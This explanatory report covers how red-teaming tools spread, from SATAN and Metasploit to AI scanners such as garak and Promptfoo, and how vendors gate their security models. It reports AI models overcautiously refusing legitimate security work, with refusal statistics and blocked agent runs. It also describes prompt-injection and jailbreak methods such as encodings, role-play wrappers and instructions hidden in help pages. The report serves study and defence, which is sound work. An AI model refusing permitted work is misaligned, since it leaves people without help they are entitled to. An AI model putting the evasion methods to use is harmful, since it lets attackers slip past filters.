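# Security red-teaming tools for ordinary developers: how they spread, what makes them usable and who benefits

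## Red teaming, its tools and who has had them

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues trace the term to the 1960s, when the US armed forces used a red team to model the Soviet Union's behaviour against a blue team that represented the United States. Computer security later borrowed the term. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a red team in its glossary as a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show the organisation what a successful attack would do and which of its defences work. Specialists distinguish this from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for ways into a particular system. The software industry uses the term more loosely, and now calls any program that carries out permitted attacks, or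 helps a person carry them out, a red-teaming tool.

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as a web form that passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. An exploit is input or code that successfully uses the flaw, such as text typed into that form that makes the database return every customer's address. Until someone has an exploit, there is often good reason to suspect a flaw but no proof of it.

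Two more terms came into use with language models, the AI systems that produce text and, in many products, also operate other software. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, such as a hidden line in an e-mail that tells an AI office assistant to forward the company's accounts. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse, for example by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. People often confuse the two, but in a jailbreak the attacker is normally the user, whereas a prompt injection may harm a user who only asked for a summary of their e-mail.

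A red team's findings depend on the tools it has. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that wants to test its vault. The bank gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who could talk an employee into opening the door. A team with the wrong tools fails to get in, and the bank feels safe from a threat that nobody tested.

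### Two families of tools

One family of tools attacks AI applications. A typical one sends many hostile prompts to the target (the system under test), records the replies, and passes them to an evaluator, which decides whether each attack succeeded. CSET examined 23 such resources and found that 18 could run tests against a target directly, while the other five only helped a tester, for instance by generating prompts. NVIDIA's Garak sends ready-made batches of attacks, and Microsoft's PyRIT can use one AI system to attack another.

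The other family of tools attacks ordinary software and is decades older. Static scanners look for flaws in code without running it. Fuzzers run a program on large numbers of odd inputs and watch for crashes. Penetration-testing kits collect working exploits, which a tester aims at a live machine. The newest tools are AI agents, language models that plan and carry out many steps using other software. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, relays a company's account that its AI system found all twelve of the flaws announced on 27 January 2026 by OpenSSL, the encryption library that much of the Internet relies on. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, describes fuzzing campaigns in which conventional fuzzers run the programs and language models work alongside them.

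A language model can therefore be the target in the first family and the attacker in either. The targets also overlap, because a chatbot or an AI agent is one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker will go for whichever part is weakest, and that testing only the model or only the software around it does not imitate any real attacker. Yet AI red teaming and traditional red teaming have developed separately. The paper cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on traditional ones. None of the traditional papers reported an attack on an AI component, and the AI papers left out the scanning and software exploitation that traditional teams routinely do.

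Sinha and colleagues disagree with people who want to keep AI red teaming separate from software red teaming, with its own reporting centres and bug bounties, on the grounds that AI differs in kind from software. But they concede one large difference. A small code change often fixes an ordinary software flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Someone whose tool finds one of these weaknesses has no patch to install and must decide how much to trust the model.

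Either kind of attack can be manual or automated. A manual tester tries something, reads the result and changes approach. Automated testing gives up that judgment to run many more tests. Most of the AI tools that CSET surveyed run a fixed list of prompts through a fixed sequence of steps, which is not much like how a determined person works. Human testers are not always inventive either. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same subject because it was easy to get harmful replies on it.

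### Why so few people had them

For a long time, hardly anyone knew how to do this work. Dan Farmer, who wrote one of the earliest security scanners as a student at Purdue University, told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that months of searching had turned up one book, a few articles and a master's thesis. Farmer then became about the sixth or seventh employee of CERT, the emergency team formed after the Morris worm, a program that swamped the young Internet in 1988. By Farmer's account, almost nobody outside CERT and a few governments knew much about Internet security.

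Skilled penetration testers tended to keep their own stock of attacks. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) describes a small consulting firm in 2003 whose testers, like those at most such firms, relied on open-source and semi-underground programs and their own scripts. Exploits also circulated publicly, but they were often useless on a paying job because their writers had hard-coded memory addresses that might not match the next machine and had left out the notes needed to adapt the code.

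Computing power was another barrier. Fuzzing works best for those who can run the most inputs. Google used it to find thousands of flaws and crashes in parts of its Chrome browser before sharing the method as a service.

The old pattern returned with AI models, and outsiders now also lacked access to the model itself. Feffer and colleagues gathered six red-teaming exercises from public reports. The company that built the model ran five of them, and the sixth took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. Handpicked experts had few limits on time or computing, and sometimes worked on a version of the model without safety guardrails, while crowd workers and conference visitors got a time slot and the ordinary interface. Using a language model to attack another usually required full access to the target's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, which companies seldom gave outsiders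 for their best systems. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one to a complete set of attacks, 38,961 of them. The sample is small and probably skewed, since companies choose what to disclose, but the skew would if anything lead us to underestimate how much stayed private.

### SATAN, Metasploit and OSS-Fuzz

Attack tools have spread beyond specialists before. In 1993, *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into It*, by Dan Farmer and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema, explained to administrators how intruders get in and how to stop them. It also mentioned a program in progress, SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks).

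SATAN scanned machines over a network at three levels. A light scan identified the type of machine, a medium scan identified its system and services, and a heavy scan checked whether important access controls were missing or broken. SATAN's developers planned a fourth level, which would break into the machine, but did not write it. For each problem, the program offered a tutorial on what it meant and how to fix it. Experts already knew about all the problems on its list. According to *Summary* (Dietz, 1995), compiled for a mailing list of system administrators, SATAN was released to selected expert sites on 24 February 1995, to major sites on 15 March and to everyone on 5 April. *Summary* also reproduces a remark by a rival scanner's author that the computer underground had had early versions for some time.

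The release of SATAN alarmed the press. *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) quoted a trade paper that compared it to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes" and an unnamed Internet figure who thought Farmer should be shot. Silicon Graphics, where Farmer had just become head of security, offered to turn SATAN into a product, give it to its own customers or suppress it, and Farmer left the company. Venema called the program a two-edged sword but pointed out that intruders already had nastier programs.

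Farmer's old employer, the CERT Coordination Center (1995), stated the worry most carefully. It granted that the flaws were not new, but warned that an easy, widely available way to find them raised the threat to every site that had not fixed them. Others could also extend the program to carry out break-ins. The same advisory gave the case in favour, that an owner who ran SATAN would see exactly what an attacker would see. Brown had described the underlying change, which was that the knowledge had always been public, but in practice only dedicated administrators had known where to look.

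No catastrophe followed SATAN's release. Klaus (1995), whose own scanner competed with SATAN, mocked the forecasts in *Re*, a mailing-list reply, but he was writing only four days after the release. Better evidence came at the end of 1996, when Farmer scanned about 2,200 Internet systems and published the results as *Shall We Dust Moscow?*. According to the survey's *Conclusions and Recommendations*, 68% of the 660 bank machines looked vulnerable, though Farmer calls the figures upper limits because the scan never tried to confirm a flaw by exploiting it. Garfinkel (1996), in *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, reported that nearly a third of the most-used websites were highly vulnerable. Without a comparable count from before April 1995, we can't tell from these results whether SATAN had made things better or worse. But the scanner and its repair instructions had been free for a year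 and a half, and many owners had apparently not acted on them.

Unlike SATAN, Metasploit could break into machines. HD Moore, a penetration tester at the consulting firm with the heap of scripts, built it in his spare time after managers ruled out any such project at work. Metasploit separates the exploit, which gets into a machine, from the payload, which runs once the exploit has succeeded, so a user can pair any exploit with any payload. Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits. Most people ignored it, and the rest told Moore that it was a terrible idea or a terrible program. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, and experienced exploit writers dismissed it as a toy for "script kiddies", novices who run other people's attacks without understanding them. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore recalled that people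 did not consider it safe to use, or in many cases even legal. Rapid7, an established security company, bought Metasploit in October 2009 and kept the core free.

In Gasperson's *Portrait*, Moore defends publishing exploits by arguing that openness always helps defenders in the long run, because it pushes them to fix flaws, which locks out attackers who rely on them. Moore admitted that many system administrators thought the project more useful to attackers. Both views could be right over different periods. Moore's argument depends on owners fixing the flaws, and it mostly leaves out the weeks before they do, when criminals can download the same tools. Farmer's bank figures suggest that the wait could be long.

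Google took another route with OSS-Fuzz, which it launched on 1 December 2016. According to Serebryany's *OSS-Fuzz*, the project was a response to Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that let strangers read a server's memory. The fuzzing programs were already public. Google added the machinery to run them continuously, along with checks that flag a program when it touches memory it should not. By the time of Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016), the service was running about four trillion test inputs a week. In an early case it found a memory error in FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, a few hours after a programmer had introduced it. The service notified the project's maintainer, who fixed the error, and then confirmed the fix, all within a day.

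SATAN and Metasploit had given the means of attack to anyone who wanted it. OSS-Fuzz reported its findings to maintainers first, with 90 days before disclosure, and accepted only open-source projects that had many users or mattered to the world's infrastructure, so attackers gained little new from it. Its aim was to make fuzzing a normal part of writing open-source software. It has made some progress, with more than 13,000 security flaws and 50,000 other bugs found and fixed across 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported 26 flaws that were found only after AI had written or improved the code connecting the fuzzer to the program. Someone still has to fix what the fuzzer finds, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), also written for Google, acknowledges that every additional finding adds to the load on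 maintainers.

Developers can now download or rent tools from both families, and the disputes of 1995 and 2003 have returned on a larger scale. What makes such a tool usable by someone who has never attacked a system and may not be able to tell a real finding from a false one? Who benefits when a company with a security team, a volunteer maintainer and a criminal can all run much the same program? And do the repairs that owners make outweigh the break-ins that the tools make easier?

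## How the tools reach ordinary developers, and on what terms

In 1995 anyone could download all of SATAN, including its checks and tutorials. Makers of newer tools more often release them in parts. These include the code that runs the tests, the collection of attacks and, for many tools, a language model that writes attacks or reads source code. A maker can give away the code, sell the newest attacks and limit access to the model to people it trusts. The attack collection also needs upkeep, because it becomes less useful as model makers train their systems against it.

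### Open-source tools from organisations that test AI

PyRIT began in Microsoft's red team. Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and garak now belongs to NVIDIA. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026*, a comparison of sixteen tools, garak is suited to scanning a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks; PyRIT is suited to security teams that want to script attacks over several turns of conversation; and Inspect is for general evaluations of models and AI agents.

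All three have licences (MIT for PyRIT and Inspect, Apache 2.0 for garak) that let anyone use, change or sell the code without asking. The makers release the whole program but don't supply a target, computing power or a second model to write the attacks. They also have no obligation to provide help, so a developer who gets stuck relies on the documentation and other users.

Programmers were still updating all three in November 2026. Smaller projects are less well maintained. By the same comparison, promptmap, which scans a single application for prompt injection, had received no new code since December 2025, and FuzzyAI, which fuzzes models for jailbreaks, had received none since February. As a neglected tool's attacks stop working one by one, its attack success rate falls, and a user can easily mistake the drop for a safer target. Free tools can also create risks. Tencent's A.I.G, which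 scans AI agents and the software around them, has a web interface with no login, so users should not expose it to the Internet.

### Mozilla's 0DIN and the attacks it sells

Mozilla collects attacks through a bug bounty run by its AI security team, 0DIN, which pays researchers who find new ways to manipulate AI systems. *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes the free scanner that the team released in 2026. The scanner runs on garak and adds a graphical interface, scheduled scans, comparisons between models and reports. Mozilla also publishes the evaluator, a library called JEF that measures how much prohibited content a reply contains.

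Mozilla offers only part of the attack collection for free. The free set has 179 community probes (packaged tests, each for one technique) covering 35 families of flaw, plus six probes from the bounty library, including Incremental Table Completion and Hex Recipe Book. All six once worked against AI systems in real use. Customers of the paid edition, which Mozilla runs for them, get nearly 500 probes for techniques that are not yet public. Mozilla promises to move more probes into the free set as it discloses them, but has set no timetable.

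So the free scanner lacks the attacks that are most likely to work today. A clean result shows that a target resists known techniques, but a small company could easily take it to mean more. Publishing all 500 would also help attackers, since each one is a working recipe. 0DIN gives the head start to its paying customers, whereas OSS-Fuzz gives it to maintainers. Mozilla partly offsets this by offering a free assessment to businesses that already run AI systems. The assessment reports an attack success rate and a comparison with the leading models, and presumably also brings in customers.

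### Promptfoo and its new owner

Ian Webster wrote Promptfoo on nights and weekends while leading the language-model engineers at the chat company Discord. Existing scanners could not detect prompt injection, or chatbots that promised customers things they had no authority to give. The project became a company in 2024. On 9 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform businesses use to run AI agents.

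Webster and D'Angelo promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. OpenAI also promised to keep it open source. Developers still get the code under the MIT licence. The free edition covers up to 10,000 probes a month, where a probe is a single request to the target, not a technique. The MIT licence imposes no such cap, so the cap presumably applies to services the company runs.

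The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* raised a worry about OpenAI owning Promptfoo, a tool that people use to test the models of OpenAI's rivals. Developers had adopted Promptfoo on the understanding that it belonged to them and not to any one vendor, and its website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. The ownership matters even if nobody cheats, because OpenAI's staff can decide which attacks to write next, which model serves as the default evaluator and how soon a competitor's new model gets proper support. If tests pass through company servers, OpenAI might also learn where competing products fail.

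The licence offers partial protection. If OpenAI neglected Promptfoo or made it less neutral, anyone could copy the last good version and continue developing it. More than 248 people have contributed code, but someone would have to pay for maintenance. Promptfoo had a new release on 25 October 2026 and new code on 9 November, so the project is active, though this doesn't show that it is neutral. A sceptical team can run garak against the same target and compare the results.

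Other makers of AI red-teaming tools have also found buyers. The security company Zscaler announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025, and the software company Anaconda announced its purchase of Enkrypt AI in August 2026. CrowdStrike, another security company, agreed to buy Dreadnode in November. These buyers do not sell leading AI models of their own, so the conflict of interest is milder. Ordinary developers may care more about the price. Of the six commercial platforms that Agent Security Index compared, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It offers a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

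### Scanners that run on a laboratory's servers

A developer can now look for flaws in ordinary software by connecting its code repository to a service run by an AI laboratory. The laboratory's model reads the code and sends back findings.

OpenAI's Codex Security began in March 2026 as a preview for business and education customers, with free access for a first group of open-source maintainers. In July OpenAI published the command-line program under the Apache 2.0 licence, but the scanner behind it still works only for approved customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner* lists thirteen sets of instructions among the public files, which direct the model's search for each class of flaw. Developers without approval can't run OpenAI's scanner, but the licence allows them to give these instructions to a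 different model, with results that depend on how good that model is.

Anthropic's competing product, Claude Security, is in public beta for Enterprise customers, who pay for the text the model reads and writes. Since August 2026 its scans have run on Mythos, the model class Anthropic considers most capable for security work. Each finding lists the type of weakness, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Customers never send Mythos a prompt because, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the greatest danger comes from malicious users who can steer the model directly, and users who can only receive a patch or an alert pose much less. For the same reason, Anthropic lets security companies build Mythos into their own products if customers see only the finished result.

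The argument is sound but incomplete. A finding is also useful to an attacker, and because much of the world's software is open source, a dishonest customer could in principle scan a copy of somebody else's library. That customer would still have to write the exploit and would leave account records.

OpenAI's Daybreak Red Team, which was in early access in November 2026, uses several AI agents to study an application's source code, look for ways in and confirm that each flaw is real. Once the developers have written a patch, it checks whether the exploit still works. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* reports that the agents work in isolated environments and that a review step controls which parts of the application they can reach. A companion product, Defense Factory, traces findings through the code and drafts patches for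 engineers to review. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, OpenAI offers red teaming to enterprises as a managed service because of the risk of misuse.

All of these services choose the attacks and keep them current for the developer. But the developer can't inspect how the scanner determines what to report, and depends on a company that can change the terms.

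### Access to the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic finished a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it thought too good at finding and exploiting flaws for general release. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access to launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. That June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

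An ordinary developer had no realistic chance of joining, but might still benefit from the repairs. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical.

In the same month Anthropic began selling Fable, a public version of the model with safeguards that block risky security work. The November versions of Fable and Mythos still share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Three days after Fable came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access under export-control rules. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI-driven penetration testing, reports that Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time, and that the government lifted the controls after eighteen days. Any team that had built its testing on these models had to wait or switch models.

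OpenAI chose to verify people more widely. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. Daybreak Red is a level of access to models, while Daybreak Red Team is the testing product. Anthropic's similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, has three tiers. The table sets out both schemes' terms in late 2026, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help pages.

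| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | What the applicant must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, secure login |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Also proof of a testing record, background checks, company-controlled devices |
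| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing of critical systems such as power grids | Also a detailed case, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Triage, code review, malware analysis, checking patches | For individuals, an ID check, a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Company review, with separate approval for the newest specialist model |

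Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past that target. A testing firm can prove itself with an industry accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known flaws. A smaller firm with neither must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report.

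OpenAI's checks on individuals are also demanding. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* mentions government ID and bank-style identity checks. Applicants need a physical security key, as a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. OpenAI does not offer the scheme in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher described being rejected after passing the ID check, though Anthropic had earlier approved them at once. Support could not escalate the case.

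These terms suit a company with a security team much better than a freelance tester. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals apply for the tier meant for penetration testing. Freelancers and small firms also work mostly for clients. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, while OpenAI prohibits it under ordinary Daybreak access and points to a partner programme. Individuals with Daybreak Blue get fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but face the same safeguards as everyone else on the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

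### When a model refuses a legitimate tester

Safeguards that keep criminals away from these models also stop people who have permission. *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), a 72news.ru article citing Axios, describes an attack on the open-source coding platform OpenCode. The attackers obtained its keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and kept up the attack for two days. Dax Raad, a co-founder, said that leading models helped investigate at first but refused once the team loaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue the investigation.

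A refusal can also disrupt the rest of a session. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that if Claude had objected to something earlier in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start over. OpenAI's published standard notice for GPT-5.5 suggests rephrasing the request or joining the verification scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that verified users still meet refusals. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports these users' complaints that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal another. Some teams have stopped using hosted models for this work and run open ones on their own machines. Colleagues of Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit dealer Crowdfense, do so partly for secrecy, since an undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars.

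In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of requests for help hardening a system, which means closing off ways into it.

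Models refused students who mentioned having permission 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. People may be more likely to mention permission when a request already looks dubious, but the statement itself probably caused much of the difference, because refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7% when the researchers reworded the requests to leave it out. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models have learned to treat the statement as a jailbreak trick, which attackers do use.

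The models in this study date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague or evasive replies as refusals, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a developer would encounter today. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) has figures for newer models. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login, and counted how many each model completed. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber, which needs Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor.

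OpenAI filled this test with requests that its safeguards exist to stop, so the 1.5% doesn't apply to everyday security questions. One sample prompt asks for a tool that bypasses the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Either a red team or a thief might need such a tool. The comparison between tiers is more useful, because it shows that an individual who passes every check OpenAI sets for Daybreak Blue gains almost nothing for work of this kind.

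Refusals also interrupt AI agents mid-task. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down computer environments, safeguards ended 73 trials. Of the resulting failures, 19 were on tasks that were impossible under the rules and 51 were on tasks with a known solution. The safeguards therefore prevented at most 51 successes, since the agents might have failed some of those tasks anyway. The most common cause was a cybersecurity refusal by Claude Opus 5 that directed the user to Anthropic's verification scheme.

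Most such safeguards rely on a classifier, a separate program that rates how dangerous each request looks, and the company blocks everything above a threshold. Requests from testers and criminals look alike and get similar scores, so a lower threshold blocks more of both. After outsiders reported a jailbreak of Fable, Anthropic improved its classifier until it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that the classifier now flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. *Agentic Security* (2026) calls this a tax on every legitimate user.

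Researchers disagree about what a model should consider instead. Campbell and colleagues want models to work out the user's intent and take proper account of permission. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes grading the request itself by how far it would advance an attack, its risk and technical difficulty, its value to defenders and how often legitimate users would make it. Users can easily fake intent in a prompt, which favours the second approach. But a penetration tester's request may be identical to an attacker's, and grading the content more carefully won't distinguish them. Verification instead involves checking who the user is, outside the conversation.

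### The argument over gating

Anthropic argues that gated access gives defenders time to fix flaws before other companies have models as strong as Mythos. In June 2026 it expected that to happen within six to twelve months, and thought some of those companies might release their models without safeguards. It also said that no AI developer it knew of had built safeguards strong enough for general release. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* makes a more modest claim, that identity checks won't prevent all misuse but reduce it when combined with other safeguards. A user who has handed over a passport has more to lose by misusing the model, and a company that keeps records can cut that user off.

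Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the network company Cisco, argues that gating now hurts defenders more than attackers. Attackers can use open models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which refuse far less, or strip the safety training out of another model. Defenders who rely on the big commercial services lose time with every refusal. Talos grants that this trade-off was worthwhile while the leading models were far ahead in reasoning. Cisco has little reason to resent gating, since it was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and has permission to build OpenAI's models into its products.

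Both sides could accept that gating becomes less valuable as free models catch up with the gated one, but they disagree about how far behind the free models still are.

A separate objection is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed. In the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the grounds for turning an organisation down include the legal environment it works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the scheme to the checks that banks run on their customers. The comparison is slightly generous to the AI companies, because banks run those checks under laws written by others, while Anthropic writes its own rules and can withdraw access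 at its sole discretion from users it thinks have broken them.

Most developers will seldom run into the access restrictions, because Anthropic lets anyone use its general models to review code, patch known flaws and triage security alerts. The restrictions become a problem when a developer wants to know whether a suspected flaw is real. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told InternetUA that this is almost impossible to determine without trying to reproduce the attack, because an apparent flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. So a developer without verified access may get a list of suspected flaws from a model that then refuses to help test them.

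## How a tool attacks an AI application

Developers can attack their own AI applications with garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo without special approval. Suppose a shop's website has a support assistant, a language model that can look up orders and read the shop's help pages. The owner fears that it will disclose one customer's order to another. An attacker could use the chat window, either asking for somebody else's order or posing as a member of staff, or could hide an instruction in something the assistant reads, such as a help page. Whether a red-teaming tool finds a leak depends on which of these routes it tries and whether someone has set it to check for disclosed orders.

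### The shared design

In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, PyRIT and two other scanners and found that all four had much the same design, with a source of attacks, then the target, an evaluator and a report. Most tools can also rewrite an attack before sending it.

What a tool tests depends on how it connects to the target. garak can attack anything that returns text when given text, including a model on a hosting service or a web address. Promptfoo's *Architecture* lists more than 30 kinds of target, including a web browser that the tool operates as a visitor would. If the shop's developer enters only the name of the underlying model, the tool will test the model alone, which has no orders to disclose. To test whether the assistant leaks one customer's order to another, the tool has to connect to the assistant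 itself, logged in as one test customer, with a second test customer's order in the database.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a chatbot that could fetch documents and send e-mail, built by Tanguy Snoeck, a consultant at the security company. The application told the model each user's permissions and relied on it to enforce them, with no check in the code. A shop's chatbot built this way has a flaw even if the model refuses every improper request during a test. If the code that looks up orders returned only the logged-in customer's, no prompt could extract anyone else's. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two designs.

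The rewriting step changes an attack's form but not its goal. A tool may translate the request, encode it in a format such as Base64, or wrap it in a role-play, so that a filter that blocks the plain version may miss the disguised one. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* estimates that most simple encodings raise the attack success rate by 20–30%. They take little compute because they don't need a second model, but they are easy to detect, and model makers have often trained their models to resist them.

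Sending the attacks also takes some care. The same prompt can fail several times and then succeed, so one attempt proves little. Attacks can also change the application. If one got the shop's assistant to alter a delivery address, every later test would run against slightly different data. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for red-teaming tools, deals with this by restoring a saved copy of the application's data between runs.

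For each attempt, garak records the prompt, the settings, the reply and the evaluator's result. Microsoft's PyRIT stores whole conversations in a database. If the target can also take actions, the record should include every request the model makes to other software. The shop's assistant, for example, might look up a stranger's order and e-mail it to an attacker while its reply in the chat looked harmless.

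The evaluator may search the reply for particular words or ask another language model to judge it, and its mistakes affect every figure in the report. garak's report groups results under a published classification, such as the security group OWASP's list of ten leading risks, and puts the most successful attacks first. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) point out in *garak* that different classifications produce different headline results, so a user should choose one that suits the application.

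### Attacks from a fixed library

garak takes after Nmap, a program that finds machines on a network by sending them data and analysing what comes back. Most of its attacks are prompts that somebody wrote in advance, and it can send thousands in a run. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counts 33 categories, each usually holding between one and five probes. Each prompt takes one call to the target. No model has to write the attacks, and many of the evaluators only match words or run a small classifier, so a library is the cheapest source per attempt.

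Against the shop's assistant, garak would try well-known jailbreaks, instructions written in invisible characters, requests for malware, and attempts to get the conversation sent to an outside server. The last kind is relevant to the owner's fear because a conversation may contain order details. But a general library has no prompt requesting another customer's order from this particular shop, so the assistant could pass every test and still reveal the order to anyone who asked for it.

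Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan makes an audit brittle and covers only part of what a user might type. To compensate, garak includes a model, trained on past successful attacks, that converses with the target and adapts to its replies.

A library of fixed attacks can still be very effective against general weaknesses. When Brokman and colleagues ran four scanners against four models, the scanners that relied on fixed attacks had clearly higher success rates than those whose attacks came from a model. garak had the widest variety, with success rates from about 20% to nearly 70% depending on the category. The scanners' results are not directly comparable, because each scanner pursued different goals and used its own evaluator to count successes. The targets were also models on their own, outside any application, and a library suits such targets best.

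### Attacks written for the application

Promptfoo normally starts with the developer's description of the application. According to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*, this description should cover what the application does, who uses it, and what each user may and may not see. A language model, called the attacker model, uses the description to write attacks. Giskard, one of the scanners that Brokman and colleagues tested, uses a similar method and has an additional model that can write the list of rules the target should obey.

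The developer chooses plugins, each of which generates attacks for one kind of flaw. The most relevant plugin for the shop tests for broken object level authorization (BOLA), a failure to check that a record belongs to the person asking for it. According to Promptfoo's *BOLA (Broken Object Level Authorization) Plugin*, such failures often look like ordinary support requests with the wrong record attached. The plugin therefore writes plausible requests from people who claim to be in a hurry or to have authority.

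A developer can also write a specific rule for the application, such as this example from Promptfoo: "Do not disclose another customer's order, ticket, or profile data." The tool then generates attacks that try to make the application break that rule and reports the results separately. It can also run separate sets of tests for different situations, such as when the user is a logged-in customer or an administrator.

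By default, Promptfoo writes only five tests per plugin, which keeps a first run cheap but gives a small sample. Snoeck ran three access-control plugins against the weak chatbot, and 93.33% of the tests passed. A manual check found a successful attack that the evaluator had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. Those percentages fit fifteen tests, with one failure at first and two after the correction. In a second run, a model kept refining each attack, and the pass rate fell to about 73%, or four failures in fifteen. Refinement probably made the attacks more effective, but a change from two failures to four could easily be chance.

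Attacks written this way can only be as good as the description. If the developer forgets to mention that the assistant reads help pages, the attacks will probably all arrive through the chat window. Promptfoo has a plugin for instructions hidden in material that feeds into the prompt, but the developer has to know to select it. The quality of the attacks also depends on the model that writes them, and Promptfoo warns that most models people run on their own machines write poor ones. By default, it uses an OpenAI model to write attacks and evaluate replies, through either the developer's own account or Promptfoo's servers. A team that keeps the default therefore sends its target's replies to outside companies, which gives some basis for the worry about OpenAI buying the tool.

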